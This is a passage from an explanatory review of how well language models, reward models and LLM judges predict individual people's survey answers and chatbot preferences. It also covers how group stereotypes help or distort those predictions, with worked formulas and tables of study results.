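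Accuracy also depends a little on when people give the answers being predicted. Opus scored about two points lower when Park and colleagues compared its predictions with answers given two weeks later, and Columbia ran its new studies months after the original questionnaires.

The kind of question matters much more, as comparisons within each study show. The records that greatly improved Opus's predictions of survey answers did not reduce its error in the economic games, and the Twin-2K-500 twins did far better on policy questions than on other questions.

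Peng and colleagues found that correlations in their new studies were lower for political outcomes than for others, and higher for personality and cognitive ability. One of the political studies asked what people think of someone who donates to both parties. Knowing Ruth's party would help a lot in predicting her view on deportation, but only a little in predicting her view of such a donor. Accuracy may depend on whether the record contains something closely related to the question, whatever its subject.

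Familiar questions alone don't seem to be enough for accurate predictions. When Park and colleagues withheld all the survey answers in the same category as the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about four points, to hardly more than that of guessing the most common answer in the full sample. The Dutch questions resemble those in the General Social Survey, but the personas came from surveys on other topics and improved the predictions only slightly.

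In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) varied how much related information the models received about each person. They used a panel of 2,058 people, apparently the Twin-2K-500 participants, and had open models predict each person's answers to one psychological questionnaire from their answers to another. The correlation between predicted and real scores averaged 0.15 to 0.21, depending on the model. When Llama 3.1 received the answers to fourteen other questionnaires, the average rose to 0.42.

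The highest correlation in that test, 0.82, was for a short conscientiousness scale. The persona for that prediction included a general personality questionnaire that also measures conscientiousness, so it in effect gave the model the answer in other words. Each correlation came from only 40 people and concerned whole questionnaire scores, not single answers, so the results can't be compared directly with the twins' 0.20. But the correlations rose when the record grew from one questionnaire to fourteen, which shows that relevant information in the record improves prediction.

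The supervised models are perhaps the best evidence of what differed between the studies, because a language model's mistaken assumptions about people don't affect their predictions. In the interview study, decision trees beat guessing the most common answer by 13.3 points. In the new Columbia studies, decision trees given the full questionnaire records achieved a correlation below 0.29. The Columbia questions were hard to predict from the Columbia records whichever method the researchers used.

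The twins in the new studies and Opus with survey answers did about equally well relative to the trees. The twins matched the correlation of trees trained on about 180 people, and Opus came close to the accuracy of trees trained on 200. The similarity depends on the measure, since the twins' accuracy only matched that of trees trained on about 75 people. But it suggests that Opus had much more relevant information, and that using the information better contributed less to its success.

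People's answers to the new questions may be less stable. Nobody has ruled this out, because Peng and colleagues asked each question only once. People may have settled views about abortion or religion but make up their minds on the spot about an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. If so, some of the twins' apparent failure would come from noise in people's answers.

On the available evidence, overlap between record and question is probably the main explanation, with a smaller contribution from newer models. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to ask Park and colleagues' participants the Columbia questions twice, then have one model predict both these answers and the General Social Survey answers from the same records. They would score everything by correlation across people, alongside an item-mean baseline. If the correlations stayed high on the Columbia questions, the richer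 records would be the cause. If they fell towards 0.20 while people's own repeated answers stayed consistent, the cause would be the questions.

Removing related material from the records step by step would separate the effect of overlap between the records and the questions from the effect of the kind of question. If accuracy on the General Social Survey fell to the level of the Columbia predictions once the records contained nothing on the same subject, familiar questions would have no advantage apart from that overlap. Training a supervised model on the same reduced records would show how much information was left at each step.

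A cheaper experiment could first determine how much newer models affect accuracy. The Columbia data are public, so anyone can give a current model the original 500 answers and have it predict the 164 outcomes.

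## Reward models and language-model judges fitted to a single user

If accuracy depends on how closely a person's record relates to the question, their past choices between chatbot answers should best predict their next one. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how to save for retirement and gets two answers, one brief and one full of worked examples. A predictor receives her question, both answers and some information about her, and must predict which answer she will prefer. Random guessing is right half the time.

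### Why a pooled reward model predicts a typical rater

A reward model gives every answer a score, r. Most reward models turn scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has a 0.88 probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices raters made as probable as possible.

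A reward model trained on pooled ratings doesn't receive the rater's identity, so when two people choose differently between the same answers, it can at best predict the share of raters who prefer each one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pair of answers that splits people 51% to 49%. A pooled model that always picks the more popular answer is wrong for 49% of people, however much data it has.

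How much a personal model could gain over a pooled one depends on why people's choices differ. Suppose half of all users would choose answer A 90% of the time, and the other half only 20% of the time. A pooled model that always predicts A is right 55% of the time. A model that predicts each group's more frequent choice is right 85% of the time (the average of 90% and 80%). But if every user would choose A 55% of the time, fitting a model to each user adds no accuracy, because the variation is all noise.

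### Personal weights on shared features

A user-specific reward model replaces the single score with a weighted sum:

P(a preferred to b by user u) = σ(w_u · (φ(a) − φ(b)))

Here φ(a) is a list of numbers describing the features of answer a, and w_u lists how much user u cares about each feature. This is the policy-capturing formula from lens-model research, except that a neural network finds the features.

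Suppose there are two features, how specific the advice is and how long the answer is, and Ruth's weights are (1.2, −0.4). She likes specific advice and slightly dislikes length. Answer a is 0.5 higher than b on specificity and 1.0 higher on length:

1.2 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × 1.0 = 0.2, and σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55

The model predicts that Ruth will choose a, with a probability only slightly above one half. If her brother has weights of (0.2, −0.4), the same pair gives −0.3 and a 0.43 probability that he will choose a, so the model predicts b. In real systems the learned features have no such labels, and many don't correspond to anything a person could name.

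Reward models are hard to fit to a single user because most users provide very few ratings. *EXACT* (2026) includes a test that trained a separate reward model for each of ten people, who had each rated about 20 pairs of answers. These personal models were right 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the underlying language model. Twenty choices are too few to work out both what matters in an answer and how much it matters to the user.

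Barreto and colleagues therefore first learn the features from many people's ratings, fitting every rater's weights at the same time. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and estimate only that user's weights, perhaps 32 numbers, by logistic regression. Unlike matrix factorization, a reward model computes its features from the text, so it can score an answer that nobody has rated.

Starting a new user's weights at sensible values also helps. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn these starting values by treating training users as if they were new. They divide each user's ratings in two, adjust the weights for a few steps on one part, and measure the error on the other. Then they adjust the shared starting values, and the features, to reduce that error. Users who are hard to predict count for more, so that the starting values don't suit only people with common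 tastes.

For the first stage, many raters are better than many ratings from each. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error in training can differ from its error on the whole population. With m raters giving n ratings each, and m large, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to:

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within is how much the error varies across one person's choices, and V_between is how much the average error varies between people. Collecting more ratings per person reduces only the V_within term, while adding people reduces both terms.

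### How many ratings it takes

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on 500 simulated users. Each user liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and always chose the answer that suited those tastes better. The model had to learn the properties from the choices of other simulated users.

| Ratings from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
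| None (pooled model) | 62.6% |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five ratings or fewer, the personal model did worse than the pooled one. It overtook the pooled model between five and ten ratings, and most of the improvement came within the first 30. A personal model could avoid the early shortfall by staying close to the pooled weights until it had more ratings.

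The features had to come from training that distinguished between raters. When Barreto and colleagues used ten ratings to fit personal weights to the pooled model's internal features, accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without personalization. Training on pooled data does little to make a model represent properties that some people like and others dislike, because those preferences cancel out.

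Simulated users are an easy case for personalized models because they never contradict themselves, their tastes are defined as weighted sums, and they disagree with one another a lot.

### Real users

The most careful test on real people so far found no benefit from personal weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write each user's weights as a sum:

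w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share w̄, and δ_u is how user u differs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a pooled model, so the change in accuracy shows what the personal part contributes. This comparison is the closest the field has come to separating normative from distinctive accuracy.

One study used 200 people from Community Alignment, a five-country dataset, with a median of 225 rated pairs each. An existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices. Fitting the weights shared by all users to this population raised accuracy to 67%. Adding the part fitted to each user changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, within the noise, and even users with more than 250 pairs gained nothing. For 60 new users, the shared weights alone scored 66.6%, compared with 65.4% after adapting to five of a user's ratings and 66.1% after adapting to fifty.

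The result was the same on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers during their own conversations with 21 language models. Here the shared weights scored about 63%, and a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than the weights of another user picked at random.

The method can find personal preferences if they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with conflicting tastes. One set of weights for all of these users was 52% accurate, while personal weights were 91% accurate. They also planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, with about 15 pairs per user, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the null result isn't simply due to too few ratings.

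The result may still be due to the features. Eldagla and colleagues took theirs from a frozen reward model that other researchers had trained without distinguishing between raters, and Barreto and colleagues got almost no gain from features of that kind. The planted preferences can't rule out this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them in terms of the same features. If the features leave out something Ruth cares about, such as whether an answer sounds condescending, no choice of weights can recover it. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the data could contain weaker or differently encoded preferences.

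They also found an error in the code for LoRe, an earlier method by Bose and colleagues, that should make readers cautious about very high scores. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the formatting alone. Accuracy was about 98% with the error and 59% without it, no better than that of a reward model never adapted to these users.

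Another study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people notice the difference. Two years after the PRISM ratings, 530 of the participants returned to talk to four AI systems without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings plus a learned code for each participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

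On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled system 4.3 points higher than the ordinary system, and the personalized system 5.8 points higher than the ordinary system. The pooled system therefore achieved about three-quarters of the personalized system's improvement without any information about who was using it. Participants liked the prompted system least, largely because its answers were shorter.

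Pooled models may capture a little information about individuals. PRISM participants wrote their own questions, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can learn which answers suit the people who ask a certain kind of question. If Ruth asks about bus drivers' pensions, her question is a cue about her. Because the questions differ, other people have usually not judged the same pair of answers, so there is no simple average to use as a baseline and the pooled model has to serve as one.

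### A language model as the judge

The alternative to fitting weights is to give a language model a description of the user, or some of their past choices, and ask it which answer the user would prefer. This needs no training and can start with a single fact about the user.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was among the first papers to check personalized judges against people's real choices. GPT-4, the best of four models, was right 73% of the time on PRISM and 64% on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions converted for the study into choices between two answers. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but one option in each pair openly reflected a fact in the persona, so the task was closer to reading comprehension.

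Dong and colleagues attribute much of the error to sparse personas, which in lens-model terms provide cues of low validity. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor does little to predict what that person likes to drink. On 300 of the survey questions, human judges who read the same personas did about as well as GPT-4, with 63.3% accuracy for the majority vote of three people and 62.3% for the model.

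For PRISM, the persona seems to have contributed nothing. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with a persona that gave only the user's religion, and their counts imply an accuracy of 72.7% with either persona. Many pairs contained one answer that was better for almost anyone. On the survey questions, which have no better or worse answer, accuracy fell from 63% with the full persona to 59% with religion alone.

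Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, therefore built a harder test. They kept only users who had rated at least five pairs of responses, and only pairs where tastes could plausibly differ on the question and five language-model judges disagreed. That left 723 people from PRISM, with a median of 22 pairs each, and 131 people, with a median of seven pairs each, from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two unnamed models.

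SynthesizeMe builds a prompt for each user in three steps. First, a language model proposes reasons for the user's past choices, and the method keeps those that best help predict the user's other choices. The model then writes a persona from those reasons. Finally, the method selects the past choices that are most useful as examples. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Predictor | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
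|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Judge with a written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| GPO, an earlier personalized reward model | 58.1% | 55.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The judge improved when given the user's past choices, but not when given only demographics or a persona. With the smallest model tested, however, demographics worked better than any version of SynthesizeMe on PRISM, so using past choices well seems to require a capable model. The personas were also only weakly specific to the user. Another language model matched 56% of them to what their own user had said they wanted from an AI, and 46% to 47% to what a random other user had said.

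The pooled reward model beat every judge by a wide margin without any information about the user. It had an advantage because Ryan and colleagues trained it on thousands of choices from the same two sources, while the judges saw at most a handful of examples. Adding personas to it raised accuracy by less than a point, well within the margin of error. On Chatbot Arena, the judge's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice, up to 15, the most the researchers tested. It is unknown whether that continues over hundreds of choices. A company with long chat histories could find out more easily than academic researchers.

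A model can score well on a personalized benchmark without knowing anything about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,830 questions with two answers written by a language model, one that meets the asker's particular requirements and one that deliberately ignores them. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, with no information about the asker. Fine-tuned personalized methods scored 49% to 68%, and a pooled model fine-tuned in the same way scored 58% to 61%.

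Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to an overlap between what these users wanted and what people want in general. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful (about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9). The users never chose between the two answers, so the benchmark measures whether a model recognises an answer written to their requirements, not whether it predicts their choices.

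In the benchmark, adding a user's past questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered, and often exceeded what it had been without them. Almost any model can pick the right answer with nearly perfect accuracy when given the true requirements, so the hard part is working out what the user wants.

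Unusually, Kirk and colleagues also measured how well users agree with themselves. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the four systems agreed on a favourite in 68.8% of cases. GPT-4o received each participant's demographics, self-description and conversations with the systems, then predicted the participant's ranking. It named the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and about 33% for always naming the personalized system, a figure implied by the odds that Kirk and colleagues report. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself instead of reading the participant's, its accuracy fell to 32.3%.

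The 68.8% comes from two questions in the same session, so people's agreement with themselves after a few weeks could be lower. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment have no comparable figure for choices between two answers, and the limit on a predictor's accuracy depends heavily on it. If people would repeat their choice on 75% of pairs, and all pairs were equally noisy, a perfect predictor could reach 85%. If they would repeat it on only 60%, the limit would be 72%, and a pooled model at 67% would already be close to it.

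### Answering only when confident

A predictor can abstain on pairs of answers it is uncertain about and leave those to the user. This works if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model predicts a 55% chance that the user will choose an answer, the user chooses it in 55% of such cases.

Suppose a calibrated model has 95% confidence in its answers on 20 pairs out of 100, 75% on 30 and 55% on 50. If it answers all of them, it will get 69 right on average. Its expected accuracy rises to 83% if it skips the 50 least certain pairs, and to 95% if it answers only the 20 most certain. A reward model that answers only when its confidence is above 80% needs a score difference of at least 1.39 in either direction, so it would skip the pair for which Ruth's score was 0.2.

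Personal calibration can help even when personal weights don't change which answer is predicted. *PEBS* (2026) starts from a pooled model that correctly predicts 64.0% of the choices of 278 PRISM participants it wasn't trained on. It then adjusts the model's scores for each rater, relying more on the population when a rater has given few ratings. Multiplying all of a user's scores by the same positive factor doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it does change the predicted probability that the user will choose it, so the model can be less sure about an erratic user than about a consistent one.

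Dong and colleagues had each language-model judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and treated 80 as the threshold for a confident answer.

| Judge and data | Share of cases above threshold | Accuracy above | Accuracy below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PRISM | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Llama 3, PRISM | 76% | 75% | 63% |
| Llama 3, OpinionQA | 45% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, OpinionQA | 97% | 57% | 57% |

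GPT-4 was more accurate when it was confident, but keeping only its confident answers left more than four-fifths of the cases unanswered. GPT-3.5 was confident in nearly every case and no more accurate when confident. Command R+ passed the confidence threshold on only two of about 3,000 survey questions, so a fixed threshold does not work the same way across models. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may estimate their certainty more accurately.

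The human judges could also rate their certainty. They were right in 30 of the 42 cases where they were confident, and GPT-4 was right in 38 of the 48 where it was confident. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

A judge can be confident, and usually right, with little information about the user. When the persona included only religion, GPT-4 was still confident about 92 of the PRISM pairs, down from 120, and was right on 88% of them, presumably because one answer was plainly better. On the survey questions, where the prediction has to come from the persona, the number of confident cases fell from 480 to 10. So an assistant that acts for Ruth only when it is confident may be accurate mainly on choices that most people would make the same way, and skip those where her taste is unusual.

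## Inference from group membership: what it adds and how it misleads

Stereotype-based inference means predicting a person's judgment from the groups that person belongs to. A persona that gives only someone's religion, for example, describes a whole group. Inference from group membership is most useful when the predictor has little other information about the person, but a group average can improve a prediction even when the person has already answered the same question.

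### Combining a group average with evidence about the person

Suppose bus drivers rate a policy 40 out of 100 on average, and Ruth once rated it 80. The best prediction of her next rating lies between the two:

estimate = group mean + reliability × (individual evidence − group mean)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the drivers' answers that is stable rather than noise. If it is 0.6, the estimate for Ruth is 40 + 0.6 × (80 − 40) = 64. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the individual estimate towards the group mean.

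Shrinkage works because more drivers have settled views near 60 than near 100. So among drivers who answer 80 on a given day, more have a settled view below 80 than above it, and the group's average settled view is below 80.

Suppose a teacher also rated the policy 80, and teachers average 70. With the same reliability, the estimate for the teacher is 76, 12 points higher than Ruth's, although both gave the same answer. A good predictor gives the group average less weight as evidence about the person accumulates, which reduces this difference. If both had answered four times and averaged 80, the reliability of that average would be 0.86 (4 × 0.6 / (1 + 3 × 0.6)), and the estimates would be 74 for Ruth and 79 for the teacher. Some people object to decisions based on population data even when the data make a prediction more accurate.

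A large difference between group averages can still be a poor guide to individuals' judgments. Suppose equal numbers of drivers and teachers give ratings that average 40 for drivers and 70 for teachers, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. Each group's average is 15 points from the overall average of 55, so the variance between groups is 15² = 225, while the variance within them is 25² = 625. Group membership therefore explains 225 / 850, or about 26%, of the variance.

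If the ratings follow a bell curve, predicting 55 for everyone gives an average error of about 23 points. Predicting each group's average reduces the error only to about 20. A randomly chosen driver will be more supportive than a randomly chosen teacher about one time in five. Yet the group averages would have a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings, much higher than the 0.20 of the Columbia twins. A predictor can therefore correlate well with people's ratings while giving every driver the same prediction.

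Ruth also belongs to many groups, such as women, Ohioans and people in their fifties. A narrow group resembles her more closely, but its average comes from fewer people and is less certain. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, handled this with a lookup table of real people's answers that uses a narrow demographic group where possible and a broader one otherwise. On ten General Social Survey questions, the table predicted 58.9% of answers exactly. A regression on the same demographics predicted 62.2%, and four language models given those demographics predicted between 49.6% and 58.9%.

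### How much groups explain in practice

Most real group differences are smaller than the one between the imaginary drivers and teachers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets in which people judged texts or descriptions of situations, for example by rating how toxic a tweet was. Facts about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70%.

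The same kind of analysis explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, though it used facts about voters' attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographics. The result shows how much predictive accuracy depends on the question. The same description of Ruth might be a good guide to her vote but almost useless for predicting whether she finds an email rude.

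Hu and Collier then put the facts about raters into prompts for six language models. GPT-4's predictions became slightly worse on three of the four datasets tested. On one set of toxicity ratings, the share of variation they explained fell from 16% to 12%. On irony detection, it rose from 3% to 5%. In a separate test on survey questions, including facts about people in the prompt worked better the more strongly those facts were related to their answers. The best model captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on real answers could explain. These models date from 2023, but facts that have little to do with the answer can't improve any model's predictions much.

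Demographics add even less once a predictor has some of the person's own answers. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open models eight of each respondent's answers, then added up to 15 demographic facts. This reduced the median model's squared error by 3% in a Pew Research Center survey about economic inequality and by 1% in a survey about national identity.

### The dispute over stereotype accuracy

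Psychologists disagree about how accurate people's beliefs about groups are. Lee Jussim and his colleagues compare these beliefs with census figures, survey averages and similar records. They argue that beliefs about racial and gender differences often correlate strongly with the real differences, and that this is one of the best-replicated findings in social psychology. They also point out that people usually rely much more on what they know about a person than on that person's group.

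Other findings are less favourable. Terracciano and colleagues reported in 2005 that beliefs about national character in 49 cultures did not match the average personality scores of people in those cultures. Jussim accepts national character as an exception, though the personality scores are open to question because people may rate themselves relative to their compatriots. In 2018, Ahler and Sood found that Americans greatly overestimated how many members of each party fit the party's stereotype. On average, they thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when the real figure was about 2%.

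Bian and Cimpian object to measuring stereotypes by asking people for percentages. People readily agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although very few mosquitoes do. If "teachers are liberal" is the same kind of belief, asking people what percentage of teachers are liberal doesn't measure that belief, and an accurate estimate doesn't make the belief accurate.

Beliefs about group differences can correlate highly with the real differences and still predict individuals poorly, because they can exaggerate those differences. Suppose a predictor estimates that drivers average 25 and teachers 85, when the real averages are 40 and 70. It ranks the groups correctly but misses each average by 15 points, as does a predictor that estimates 55 for everybody. Both have an average error of about 23 points for individuals, so doubling the real difference cancels the whole benefit of knowing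 the groups.

### Exaggerated, flattened and reversed differences

Language models can greatly exaggerate group differences. Among the Americans in the data Chen and colleagues used, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models. The newer and larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

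Those are extreme cases. For the typical General Social Survey question, group membership explained about 3 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Even so, relying on the models could lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues imagined a company or campaign looking for the group that holds an attitude most strongly. The models made the differences between groups two to four times too large and picked the wrong group in half of the American cases.

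Some of this exaggeration comes from making a model choose a single answer. If 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement, a predictor that gives each person's most likely answer will predict that every conservative agrees and no liberal does. This turns a 10-point difference into a 100-point one, even though the predictor's estimates for both groups are correct. But the models also exaggerated when they gave a probability for every possible answer, so forced choices probably don't explain all of the exaggeration.

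Wang, Shan and Ku found the opposite error: models understated differences between groups. They averaged each model's probabilities over the members of each group and compared the resulting group differences with 2,549 differences between real groups. The median model's differences were only about a fifth as large as the real ones. Chance makes some of the selected human differences too large, so even a good predictor would underestimate them. But a regression trained on real answers recovered 74% of their size in one survey and 55% in the other.

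The models reproduced 76% of group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other.

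About a quarter of the clear religious differences that the models predicted in the Pew survey were in the wrong direction. For example, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to think that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven models predicted the reverse. On that question, those models would have predicted an individual Catholic's answer more accurately if they had ignored religion.

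*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) also found that models make little use of demographics. Replacing all of a person's demographic details in the prompt changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and racial attributes had the weakest effect.

The difference in method may explain part of the contradiction. Suppose a model gives conservatives a 52% chance of agreeing with a statement and liberals a 48% chance, when the real figures are 60% and 40%. Averaging the model's probabilities gives a four-point difference between the groups, a fifth of the real one. Taking its most likely answer for each person gives a 100-point difference, five times the real one. The same model would therefore appear to understate the group difference in one study and exaggerate it in the other. The studies also used different questions and models, and nobody appears to have scored one set of predictions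 both ways.

Park and colleagues measured how much models exaggerate the link between people's political ideology and their attitudes. In the participants' own General Social Survey answers, the correlation between an attitude and ideology had an average strength of 0.26. In Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, it was 0.57 when the model had only demographics, which included ideology, and 0.38 when it had interviews and survey answers. In the fine-tuned open model's predictions, it was 0.32.

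The correlation should be somewhat higher in a model's answers than in people's, because people's answers contain more noise, which weakens it. If 60% of the variation in people's attitudes were stable, removing the noise would raise their correlation from 0.26 to about 0.34. That would explain much of the excess that remained when the model was given interviews and survey answers, but not the 0.57 when it was given only demographics.

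### Treating a group as uniform

A predictor can be right about a group's average and still hide how much its members differ. If drivers' ratings of a policy average 40 with a standard deviation of 25, about a third of drivers rate it above 50. With no other information, 40 is still the best prediction for each driver. But anyone who treats a thousand of these predictions as a thousand drivers' answers would wrongly conclude that no driver supports the policy.

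In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had four models answer open questions as members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 real members of these groups. The models' answers were less varied than people's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours the typical view in a group over rarer ones.

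They also asked people outside each group to answer as they imagined a member would. On questions about a group's own experience, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' real answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. This is probably because writers rarely identify themselves in their text, so much of what a model associates with a group's name may come from outsiders writing about the group.

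Two changes to the method helped but did not solve either problem. Increasing the randomness of the models' word choice made their answers more varied. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real members. The four models date from 2023, but similar problems have appeared since. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models sometimes switched language when they simulated Hispanic people, and linked this to the stereotype of Hispanic Americans as perpetual foreigners.

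People who inspect simulated answers may not notice these errors. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes as realistic while questioning unfamiliar ones. The study recommends measuring variation within groups as well as differences between them. In its example, a city cuts back online outreach to conservative residents because all of them prefer paper forms in a simulation.

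### When the model has to guess the group

A chatbot often relies on group memberships it hasn't been told about. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes how language models infer a user's characteristics from indirect cues in a conversation and represent them in their internal activity, without being instructed to. Research summarised in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's answers vary with a user's apparent politics, found that models then change their answers in line with stereotypes about race, gender, age, income and disability. A name alone can trigger assumptions about someone's culture.

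Guessing a person's group adds another source of error, and a good predictor would allow for it. Suppose drivers give an average rating of 40 and teachers 70. A model infers each person's profession from their wording, but 20% of the people it labels as drivers are teachers, and 20% of those it labels as teachers are drivers. It should then predict 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46 for people labeled as drivers and 64 for those labeled as teachers, a difference of 18 points. If it predicts 40 and 70, as if every label were correct, it exaggerates the difference even though it has the right average for each profession.

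### Group labels against individual evidence

Shrinkage gives the group less weight as evidence about the person accumulates. To test whether language models do this, Wang, Shan and Ku gave them eight of a respondent's real answers and the demographic profile of another respondent chosen at random. If a model relied mainly on the answers, its predictions would still reproduce many of the differences between the groups the respondents actually belonged to.

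Without any profile, the median model reproduced 23% of those differences in the Pew survey. With someone else's profile, it reproduced only 12%. But when the researchers grouped these same predictions by the profile in the prompt, the models reproduced 36% of the differences. For example, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. With swapped profiles, the median model's predictions differed by 51 points between prompts stating these two incomes, but by only two points between people who actually had them.

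Nothing indicated to the models that the profiles were false, so following them was partly reasonable. A regression trained on real answers also followed the false profiles, but it still reproduced 27% of the differences between the real groups, more than twice the median model's share. The eight answers therefore contained information that the models underused, relying on the label instead.

### Five distortions in digital twins

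Peng and colleagues gave their twins far more individual evidence, namely each participant's answers to 500 questions. They identified five ways in which the twins still differed from people:

- insufficient individuation, or staying too close to the answers the model gives with no information about the person
- stereotyping, or relying too much on demographics
- unequal accuracy across groups
- ideological bias
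- hyper-rationality, or behaving as if people were better informed and more logical than they are

Park and colleagues later checked for all five in their interview study.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and Peng and colleagues describe them as shrunk towards the model's default answer. They propose matching the human spread as a benchmark for progress. This makes sense for simulating a population, but at a correlation of 0.2 it would make predictions of individuals worse. The default may also be wrong, which is a more serious problem. If the model's default for drivers is 60 when their true average is 40, the shrinkage formula turns Ruth's 80 into 72 instead of 64.

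To test for stereotyping, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with versions built from demographics alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, the twins' answers differed by an average of 13.2 points from the demographic versions' answers and 25.2 points from the real people's. The twins' closeness to the demographic versions isn't conclusive evidence of stereotyping, because a predictor with weak evidence about a person should stay close to the group average.

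Park and colleagues found the same tendency when Opus received only participants' short descriptions of themselves. Its answers agreed with a prediction from demographics 75% of the time and with the participant 60% of the time, a difference of 15.6 points before rounding. When Opus received only interviews or only survey answers, it still agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by two to three points. With both, it agreed with the participant 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction.

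A better test is whether a model is right when it departs from the demographic prediction. With the short self-descriptions, these departures matched the participant's answer 39% of the time, no better than the 42% the demographic prediction would have achieved. With interviews and survey answers, the departures matched 64% of the time, compared with about a quarter for the demographic prediction. Opus was therefore using real information about the individuals, which closeness to the demographic prediction alone can't show.

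Accuracy also differed between groups. The Columbia twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The next table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups that Opus predicted best and worst in the interview study. The last column shows the same difference for how accurately participants repeated their own answers.

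| Grouped by | Demographics | Interview and survey | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Household income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political views | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Richer information narrowed the gaps by education, income and political views, but the gap by religious attendance grew. Interviews without survey answers also widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. The gap between men and women stayed below one point throughout.

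The retest column suggests that much of the remaining inequality in accuracy comes from how consistently people answer. Opus was least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000, and these groups also changed their own answers the most over two weeks. If one group answers less consistently than another, a predictor can be equally accurate for both only if it predicts the more consistent group less accurately than it could.

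When given interviews, Opus was also least accurate for political moderates, whom the Columbia twins predicted relatively well. The difference in scoring may explain this. Peng and colleagues measured the distance between prediction and answer, which tends to be small for people near the middle of a scale, while Park and colleagues counted exact matches.

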